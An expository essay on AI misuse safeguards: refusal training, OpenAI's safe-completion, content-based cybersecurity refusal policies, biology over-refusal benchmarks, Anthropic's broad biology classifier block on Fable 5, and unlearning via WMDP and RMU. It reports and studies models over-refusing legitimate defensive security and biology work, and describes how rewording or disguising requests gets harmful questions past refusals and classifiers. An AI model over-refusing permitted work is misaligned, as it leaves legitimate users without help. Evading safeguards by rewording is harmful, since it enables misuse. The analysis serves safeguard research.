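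The effect was much larger on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices with AI used models with safeguards, but 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, so under-refusal was evidently common in mid-2025.

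The two studies are reasonably consistent if models are good at supplying knowledge but poor at teaching hands-on skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, reaches a similar view of the evidence. But both studies used mid-2025 models, now well out of date, and Anthropic's tests of the newer Fable 5 pointed to significant uplift. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly carry out biological design work themselves, which helps people who lack the skills and lets experts test far more designs.

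Uplift to experts is particularly hard to prevent with refusals. The September review predicts that specialists will mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A specialist who meant harm would ask for the same things as an honest colleague, in the same technical language, so their requests would be very hard to tell apart. A novice who wanted to make a dangerous virus might stand out more, because few honest users combine such an ambitious aim with such elementary questions. Refusals are therefore probably better at stopping novices, who are the least likely to succeed.

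Uplift also depends on what else is available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a model already on the market, to see what releasing Beam would add. This seems the right comparison for a company deciding whether to release a model. But if one capable model answers freely, every other company's refusals prevent less harm while still hindering honest users almost as much.

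### What "structurally inadequate" could mean

Critics who call refusals structurally inadequate could mean several different things, and the argument supports some of them much better than others.

This argument could mean that refusals can't distinguish honest users from malicious ones. The statistical limit proves this for requests that both groups send in the same proportions, but not for outright requests for weapons, where the content does separate the groups.

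A refusal's inability to tell users apart doesn't imply that refusals can't prevent harm, which is one possible reading of the argument. A model that reliably refused every question about virology would give attackers no help with virology, even if it had no information about who was asking.

A more plausible complaint is that refusals can't prevent harm without blocking too much beneficial use. That depends on p, H and B, so it could be true of emails and false of instructions for growing a dangerous virus. No argument about the structure of refusals can settle the question, because the answer changes with what models can do and what other tools attackers have.

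The mildest claim is that refusals alone aren't enough, and hardly anyone disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as the scanners that catch phishing emails, but they say explicitly that aligning models isn't useless. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their view on this point than the two titles suggest. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

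*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more optimistic about refusals but doesn't rely on them alone. It calls safeguards in the model "fairly robust" when developers combine refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. It reports that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. The survey by Bengio and colleagues, published a year later, was less reassuring about determined users. *Superintelligence Strategy* also adds identity checks, government testing and legal liability, and compares the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others.

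Robustness of this kind measures how hard it is to extract an answer the developer meant to withhold. It doesn't answer the argument about grey-zone requests, because the developer of a helpful model may well have meant to give the answer about surface proteins. The cheese comparison also works only if the holes are in different places. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. But refusal training, an input filter and an output filter all work from content. If an attacker's question is identical to a vaccine researcher's, all three will pass it for the same reason, so the second and third layers add no protection.

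To tell users apart, another safeguard has to use information that the refusal doesn't. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI companies verify virologists before giving them dual-use capabilities, then withdraw access from anyone who tries to misuse it. They class training models to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" technical problem, but checking that customer information is true as a "wicked" one, with no clear point at which it is solved.

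## Training a model to refuse, and training it to limit detail

A developer that can't tell which users mean harm can still change what the model gives everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 by replacing refusal training, which relies on the user's apparent intent, with safe-completion.

Refusal training for o3, the older model, had two stages. In the first, OpenAI gave a model requests along with the company's written safety policy, and recorded its reasoning and answers. A second model helped filter out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the remaining requests and trained o3 on these examples, so that it had to learn the policy instead of looking it up. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

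OpenAI found that a small change of wording could determine whether o3 refused. The model answered the firework question in full, but refused when a second prompt opened by asking how to light the material at a distance and then requested exactly the same information. In its reasoning, o3 treated the first prompt as a technical calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device. The refusal gave very little protection, because anyone who received it could have obtained the same specifications by using the first wording.

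### How safe-completion works

Safe-completion keeps both stages of training but changes what the model learns in each. In the first stage, the examples now show three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full, because the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
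- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative, because it can't safely fulfil even part of the request.

In the second stage, two AI graders read the prompt and the final answer, and each gives a score from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 if the breach is severe or definite, and somewhere in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by offering a useful alternative. The reward is then

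reward = helpfulness × safety.

The table shows how this could work for the firework question, using invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of the specifications | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and a checklist for the supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training would favour the general guidance, because the full specifications receive no reward, however useful they are, and the bare refusal receives little, even though it is perfectly safe.

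Multiplying the scores also lets extra helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. If an answer with a few specifications scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe answer gets. Whether the model learns to stay within the limit on detail therefore depends on how much the safety grader deducts for small breaches.

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, models were supposed to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, as well as requests that came too close to that. Under the new one, the standard is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how thieves commonly steal cars.

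Intent still matters when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even information that the policy otherwise allows. This seems sensible, but it only affects attackers who announce their plans.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

OpenAI tested safe-completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collecting four answers to each prompt from each model. It made two comparisons, and only one isolates the effect of the new method.

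In the controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, intending them to differ only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe.

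The safe-completion version was also more helpful, but mostly on malicious prompts, where its safe answers scored over a point higher on a scale of 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, safety education scores 2, and a concrete alternative can score 3, so the gain largely reflects more informative refusals. On benign and dual-use prompts, the improvement was statistically significant but small.

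The production comparison compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These improvements are larger, but they can't be credited entirely to safe-completion because GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's result on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version's safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

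The safety scores also depend on OpenAI's own policy, which the graders applied and the models had learned in training. A high score shows that a model follows that policy well, but not that the policy sets the right limits.

OpenAI partly addressed this by having people who weren't shown the policy review answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which.

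| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled: refusal training** | 87% | 30% |
| **Controlled: safe-completion** | 90% | 53% |
| **Production: o3** | 85% | 32% |
| **Production: GPT-5** | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' judgements suggest that the benefits don't come only from OpenAI's definition of safety. The controlled result is more informative, and it showed a much clearer gain in helpfulness than in safety.

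### Whether a general answer is a safe one

Safe-completion relies on the idea that removing operational detail makes an answer safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this on 20 models from several developers. They used AI models to produce 115 sets of prompts on subjects including hazardous substances, computer intrusion and fraud. Each set presents the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose.

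The grader judged 58% of models' high-level answers to ambiguous prompts unsafe, which was no better than the 52% for direct answers. A general answer can still explain a mechanism or point out where a system is weak. Models were also less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked to plan it, even though a plan looks more dangerous.

Answers that turned the request into a safer task were unsafe only 19% of the time. For example, a model could respond to a question about getting into a locked account by explaining the provider's recovery process. GPT-5 did something similar when it offered to draw up a checklist for the firework supplier. Models may tend to reframe the easier prompts, so reframing may not explain the whole difference, but removing detail is clearly not enough by itself.

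Wording also still affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tried five wordings of each ambiguous prompt. On average, models answered all five safely for only 53% of the prompts, and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers for another 25%. OpenAI had found much the same problem in o3, although most of the 20 models came from other developers and may have had quite different safety training.

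GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the best overall score for being helpful without being unsafe, but it still answered some prompts unsafely. When the researchers returned to those prompts and asked it what kind of answer would be appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. The model could often recognise the risk when asked directly, but didn't act on this when writing an ordinary answer.

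An AI grader made all of these safety judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Its harm scores on dual-use prompts differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3, while individual human raters differed from the other raters by 0.56 points.

There is some evidence that, in biology, safe-completion changed what users received in place of dangerous information more than it changed how often models withheld that information. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts, 398 of which a model should refuse to answer for the general public. GPT-5 withheld the requested information on 73.4% of these hazardous prompts and o3 on 73.1%. The benchmark counts a generic answer as a refusal, so a safe overview scores the same as an outright refusal. It also doesn't grade the severity of unsafe answers, on which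 OpenAI reported a large improvement.

### Judging security requests by their content

In computer security, defenders often need help with the tasks that look most like attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested three models on prompts from students defending systems in a competition. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden systems (close off their weaknesses), but none of the requests to analyse logs. The models date from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so current rates may be quite different.

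Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. People may be more likely to mention permission when a task looks suspicious, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because removing these statements from the same requests reduced the refusal rate to 13.7%. The risk of false claims could justify ignoring such statements, but these models seem to have treated them as a sign of bad intent.

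Refusals also seemed to depend more on a prompt's overall meaning than on particular words. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from that meaning, and another to predict them from security terms and claims of authority. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the first would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time and the second about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Models had apparently learned to avoid requests close in meaning to attacks, and defenders have to make such requests.

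*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, by researchers at the AI security company Irregular and the University of Zurich, proposes a way to write better refusal policies. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that three leading models refused a request to collect login details and delete the logs, but complied when only the stated purpose changed. The framework therefore ignores stated intent, and experts instead rate the technical content of a request on five properties.

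| Property | What the experts judge | What a high rating favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive action contribution** | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Refusing |
| **Offensive risk** | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Refusing |
| **Technical complexity** | How much security expertise the answer would demonstrate | Either |
| **Defensive benefit** | How much the answer could improve somebody's security | Answering |
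| **Expected frequency for legitimate users** | How often honest users make such a request | Answering |

A request to scan a company's code illustrates the first property. Looking for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and looking for security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit for each flaw, it does a meaningful part of the attacker's work, and if it then finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it does nearly all of it. A policy that treated "finding vulnerabilities" as a single topic would not distinguish between these cases.

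Technical complexity can count for or against answering a request. A sophisticated answer gives an unskilled attacker abilities that would otherwise take years to learn, but it does the same for a small organisation with no security expert.

These properties are close to the quantities that determine whether refusing everyone is worthwhile. Contribution, risk and complexity help estimate the harm an answer could do, and defensive benefit indicates what an honest user would lose from a refusal. A request that honest users rarely make is also somewhat more likely to be malicious, but Irregular calls this a weak signal because plenty of legitimate work is rare.

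The framework leaves developers to decide which requests to allow. One of its example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and Irregular warns that this would probably block many useful defensive requests. A developer could choose a more permissive policy, but either way it would have to state which risks it accepts and why. This would make some mistakes easier to notice. The framework's example of "essential" defensive benefit is a request to configure and harden an organisation's security systems, the kind of task that models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused most often.

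Experts currently assign the ratings by hand, and they don't always agree. A developer would need a classifier to assign them automatically. The framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. It can make refusals more consistent, but the statistical limit on telling users apart still applies.

### Why biology benchmarks disagree about over-refusal

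Recent benchmarks give very different impressions of how often models refuse legitimate biology. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered over 98% of benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, and also refused the largest share of hazardous prompts. SecureBio's summary of its own benchmark, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode for most general access models".

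*RefusalBench* found that some models refuse far more benign prompts. These prompts are requests for help with computational work on ordinary human proteins, such as designing a molecule that binds to one. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, although most of the other models refused fewer than 7%. The difference between the two benchmarks is especially large for GPT-5.5, which answered roughly 98% or more of the benign prompts in *BioTIER*.

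Much of this disagreement is probably about who counts as a legitimate user. The benign set in *BioTIER* covers harmless biology and general or widely known information about risky subjects. Another 149 prompts cover research with notable potential for misuse, including detailed methods for engineering viruses. *BioTIER* says models should answer these for verified researchers but refuse them for the public, so refusing an unverified virologist counts as a success. *BioTIER* gives a fair idea of what a student or curious reader would experience, while *RefusalBench* is closer to the experience of a professional protein designer.

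In *RefusalBench*, models also refused more often when somebody could use the answer more directly. The four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme, even though both involved human proteins with no flagged risk. A safeguard like this affects professionals most, because they are more likely to need answers they can use directly.

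Stricter refusals don't always make a model safer on these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while both refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 might have been harder to trick, which *RefusalBench* didn't test, but on these prompts the change only hurt legitimate users.

Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. Its refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on benign prompts barely changed. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. So any single figure for over-refusal or under-refusal may be out of date within weeks.

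Some of these refusals come from separate filters rather than from how developers train the models. Gemini's improvement coincided with a switch to refusals from a separate filter. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which adapted its routine tasks from published research, filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model refused 4%. The model could refuse only the tasks that the filters hadn't already blocked, and it refused about one in 15 of those. Retraining GPT-5.5 to give better partial answers would not help a researcher whose request the filter had blocked.

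### Who can do without the detail

Limiting detail works best when the harm depends on operational detail and the honest user only needs an overview. A car owner who wants to know whether a steering lock is worth buying can learn enough from a summary of how thieves usually work. The summary is of little use to a thief, who would need to know how to defeat a particular lock. In this case, safe-completion helps the owner more than a refusal would and adds little risk for everyone else.

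An engineer who designs those locks needs the same detail as the thief, because improving a lock requires knowing exactly how somebody might defeat it. The summary is therefore hardly more useful to the engineer than a refusal.

A professional also loses less when the withheld detail is available elsewhere. GPT-5 directed the person asking about fireworks to the manufacturer's data sheets, which a licensed technician would probably consult anyway. But if an attacker can read them too, withholding the figures doesn't prevent much harm. When the detail is hard to find, withholding it hinders both the attacker and the professional more.

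Limiting detail is unlikely to work when the vaccine researcher asks about viral surface proteins. An overview of how antibodies work would tell the researcher nothing new, and any answer detailed enough for the researcher would also be useful to the attacker.

OpenAI's gains in helpfulness don't show how well safe-completion serves people like this. The prompts came from ChatGPT users in general, and OpenAI chose reviewers for their record on office-type "knowledge-worker" tasks, not for expertise in virology or security. Its AI graders could also give a safe answer 3 points out of 4 for offering a concrete alternative. A virologist who asked for a laboratory protocol and received biosafety guidelines might well have given that answer only 1 point.

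## Blocking a whole field: Claude Fable 5 and biology in 2026

When a professional biologist and an attacker need the same detail, a company can keep it from the attacker by withholding it from both. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that blocked almost every request about biology. It loosened them two months later, and the change shows which requests a better classifier could allow and which stayed blocked.

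### How a classifier decides what to block

A classifier's written rules define which content is "in scope", meaning that the classifier should catch it. After training on examples that follow these rules, a classifier typically gives each new request a score, and the system blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. (Anthropic calls the dividing line a "boundary".) The table uses invented scores to show which of five requests the system would block at two different thresholds.

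| Request | Score | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why might natural selection favour tall giraffes? | 0.25 | Blocked | Allowed |
| What does this blood test result mean? | 0.30 | Blocked | Allowed |
| An attacker's question disguised as coursework | 0.50 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Which viral surface features do antibodies recognise? | 0.70 | Blocked | Blocked |
| An explicit request for a weapon | 0.99 | Blocked | Blocked |

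Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 releases the two harmless questions, but also the disguised one. Better training can avoid some of this trade-off. If it raised the disguised question's score to 0.65, the 0.6 threshold would block it and still release the harmless ones. But training can't help with the question about antibodies, which gets the same score whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker sends it.

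The lower threshold also catches some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a harmful request may score lower than it should. The right margin also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's computer-security classifiers because the model had become more capable.

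Some systems check requests in two stages to save computation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes one that Anthropic uses for computer security on Claude Opus 5. A small probe checks every request by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which evaluates the request and the answer. The second model can clear false alarms, but requests that the probe misses never reach it.

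### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, while a small group of vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic had previously used classifiers to block only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model.

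Anthropic doubted that the narrow block was still enough, saying that well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky research and that models had become better at real scientific work. The first concern explains much of the new block's breadth, since trained biologists can word their requests as any other laboratory would.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, separates two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. At the higher level, it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower level and judged that it fell short of the higher one, though this call was much less clear than for earlier models. It still concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had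 no safeguards.

The strongest piece of evidence about the higher level came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an AI specialist to design ways to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three produced better plans than any of them. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

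This suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but six pairs is a small sample. The exercise had no comparison group without AI, so the time saved is the graders' estimate. The exercise also illustrates how closely beneficial and harmful uses are connected, since Anthropic treated success at protecting crops as evidence about the ability to develop weapons.

A trial closer to the feared misuse had mixed results. Five teams developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. The non-experts reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that its first plans were too optimistic.

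Anthropic's launch announcement gave an example from gene therapy. Some therapies use a harmless virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, and their designers need to know whether a modified virus will still assemble its outer shell. Mythos 5 predicted this better than specialised protein software, and Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. This is a good example of a dual-use skill, but a weaker argument for sending requests to Opus 4.8, because every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, had also beaten that kind of software, according to the system card. Mythos 5 did score highest and handled misleading data better.

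Anthropic's schedule also affected how much it blocked. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner, and later estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers and office workers therefore got the model earlier, but biologists faced broader blocking.

### What the block cost users

Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because that figure is an average, a biologist could run into the biology block every day while a programmer who never asks about biology might not notice it.

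An informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of what the classifier was blocking. Its author, who published it on a website called seconds0 without giving a name, took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions used to test AI models. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%):

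| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how muscles recover after intense exercise. Neither would help anyone make a weapon, so the test is good evidence that the classifier blocked questions because of their subject and not because they were dangerous.

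The percentages are less informative. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, and across the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine the rate was 72%. The author tested only one configuration at one point in time, using the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. High-school biology had a worse rate than virology, but with so few questions, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were the same.

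How much a user lost also depended on what happened after the block. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, but developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The seconds0 author used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got an error message for each blocked question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who didn't check the log could mistake Opus's answers for Fable's.

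A student who got the fallback lost very little, because Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same test. A researcher could lose considerably more. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

With a fallback, the company therefore has to weigh only what an honest user loses by getting Opus's answer instead of Fable's against the extra help that Fable would have given an attacker. Both are close to zero for the giraffe question but may be large for professional virology.

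### What the August revision changed

Anthropic had expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate biology users. After the launch, and a suspension of both models following a US export order in June, it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules. The new rules, which internal and external experts commented on, described benign uses in more detail. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and released it on 7 August.

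This revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Healthcare professionals could now get more help with clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The 85% is a reduction in total fallbacks, so it mostly reflects the most common kinds of question. Suppose the original classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. If the new classifier allowed 850 of the everyday questions, fallbacks would drop by 85% even though all 100 research questions still caused them.

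Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the result more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the same example, that would unblock 765 of the 900 everyday questions and cut total fallbacks by 76.5%, again without helping any researcher.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves these researchers out. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request is outside the classifier's scope, and under its rules professional virology is in scope. Blocking a vaccine researcher is an over-refusal, but it follows those rules and isn't counted as a false positive, so Anthropic could eliminate all false positives and still block every virologist.

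The announcement also didn't include the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no numbers for either version. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction in fallbacks came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary.

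A large increase in danger seems unlikely, because most of the questions Anthropic meant to stop blocking were about school biology and everyday health. But the original margin existed partly to catch attackers who disguise their requests, and a disguised request might now look like one of the newly permitted questions. Anthropic could have tested for this by running both classifiers on the same disguised harmful requests, and then published the two miss rates. It might not want to tell attackers how often they would succeed, though overall rates would reveal little about how to evade the classifiers.

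### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the launch could set a new pattern, in which a more intelligent model arrives with changes that address customers' concerns. Fable 5.1 kept the revised biology classifier, and requests involving life sciences research and development still went to Opus models. Scientists who wanted Fable 5.1's help with that work had to apply for the Life Sciences Verification Program, a vetting scheme that had just enrolled its first participants.

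Anthropic kept these restrictions because it had found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5, though still below the higher level of biological risk. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of this judgement, recommended independent risk assessments, new tests developed with third parties and larger trials with human participants. These would also help establish whether the block is justified, since much of the public evidence about the model's uplift comes from Anthropic, which sells it.

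Anthropic went further in computer security. It allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, which helped cut interventions by Claude Code's security safeguards by about 60% per session. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the classifier had become able to distinguish programmers from intruders. Anthropic seems to have decided that helping defenders was worth the risk of also helping some attackers. What a company blocks therefore depends on how much harm it is willing to risk as well as on what its classifier can distinguish. Anthropic wasn't willing to take the same risk with professional virology.

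Fable 5.2, available by mid-November, was again the restricted version of a Mythos model. At the end of the month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of somebody using AI to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, refers to a separate delay in training Anthropic's next model.

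Anthropic released Fable 5 first and improved its filters afterwards. The November pause reversed that order. This suggests that Anthropic no longer thought a broad block was enough to make a new model ready for the public. The pause concerned misuse filters in general, so it doesn't show that the biology classifier had failed.

### A structural limit or an accepted price

Critics can reasonably treat this case as evidence that refusals have a structural limit. Anthropic had a strong incentive to let researchers use its best model, and it spent weeks improving the classifier with expert advice. The questions it stopped blocking were mostly ones that attackers don't need answered. For knowledge that vaccine researchers and weapon-makers both need, it turned to checking who the user was.

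The case doesn't prove the critics right, because Anthropic never published an attempt to separate honest professional requests from malicious ones by their content. Some professional work may be safe to allow, as Anthropic judged finding vulnerabilities to be. But Anthropic's own explanation, that attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, is very close to the critics' argument.

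Anthropic's defenders can reply that the block served its purpose, which was to keep a dangerous ability from everyone without special access. That doesn't require telling users apart. Anthropic said in advance that the block would inconvenience biologists, reduced the problem within two months and left them with a capable model in the meantime. If the potential harm is a pandemic, even a small reduction in risk could justify a lot of inconvenience.

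These two views are compatible, because blocking a whole field may be worthwhile even if a classifier can't distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones. The evidence for a structural limit on classifiers is stronger than the evidence that the block was worthwhile. Anthropic has not published estimates of how much misuse the block prevented or how much research it delayed, and it would need both to show that the block was worthwhile.

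How well the block protects against the attackers it was meant to stop is also uncertain. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its weights, but did not believe such states were prioritising this. The classifiers are therefore most useful against groups that have the skill to benefit from the model but can't steal it, and nobody has published an estimate of how many such groups exist.

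The block also holds back more useful research as models improve. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs, nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Molecular design is among the subjects Anthropic kept blocked in August, so a drug researcher without special access now loses more than the Fable 5 results suggest.

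## Removing the knowledge: unlearning and filtered training data

Refusal training, safe-completion and classifiers all leave the knowledge in the model and try to control when the model uses it. A developer could instead remove the hazardous knowledge. The model then wouldn't have to guess anyone's intentions, and an attacker who tricked it into cooperating would still get no useful answer. But the developer has to decide which knowledge is hazardous, remove it, and check that the model hasn't lost anything else.

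### What the WMDP questions stand in for

Researchers usually measure removal with a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about computer security and 408 about chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to develop.

The questions are a proxy because a public test on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest level is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest is instructions for making a particular weapon. The questions cover the level in between, which includes expert virology. Each one tests something an attacker would need to learn first, something closely related to the dangerous knowledge, or one component of it. A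 model that does badly on them probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after they removed knowledge from it. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model.

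A bigger problem is that honest specialists also work at the middle level. One of the six biology categories is viral vectors, the gene-carrying viruses used in gene therapy. Li and colleagues recognised the medical benefits of this research but doubted that the general public gains much from access to it. They may be right, but gene therapy companies do benefit. Li and colleagues were more cautious about removing chemistry knowledge. They weren't sure it would be worth the loss to the model, so they used the chemistry questions only for measurement.

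### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues also developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that works on the model's activations (its internal calculations). It needs a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. For biology, the forget set was the research papers behind the test questions. For computer security, it was passages about offensive techniques from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set came from Wikipedia.

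RMU then trains the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in a random direction and make them much larger, so the later layers can't process them properly. It also trains the model to keep its activations on ordinary text close to what they were before.

For each token t (a word or part of a word), let A(t) be the activations of the model being changed and A₀(t) those of the original. The two aims become

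forget loss = average of |A(t) − c × u|² over the hazardous text,

retain loss = average of |A(t) − A₀(t)|² over the ordinary text.

Here u is the random direction, which stays fixed throughout, and c sets how large the activations should become. Training tries to minimise

forget loss + α × retain loss.

A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the forgetting. Li and colleagues needed to adjust only three of the model's layers.

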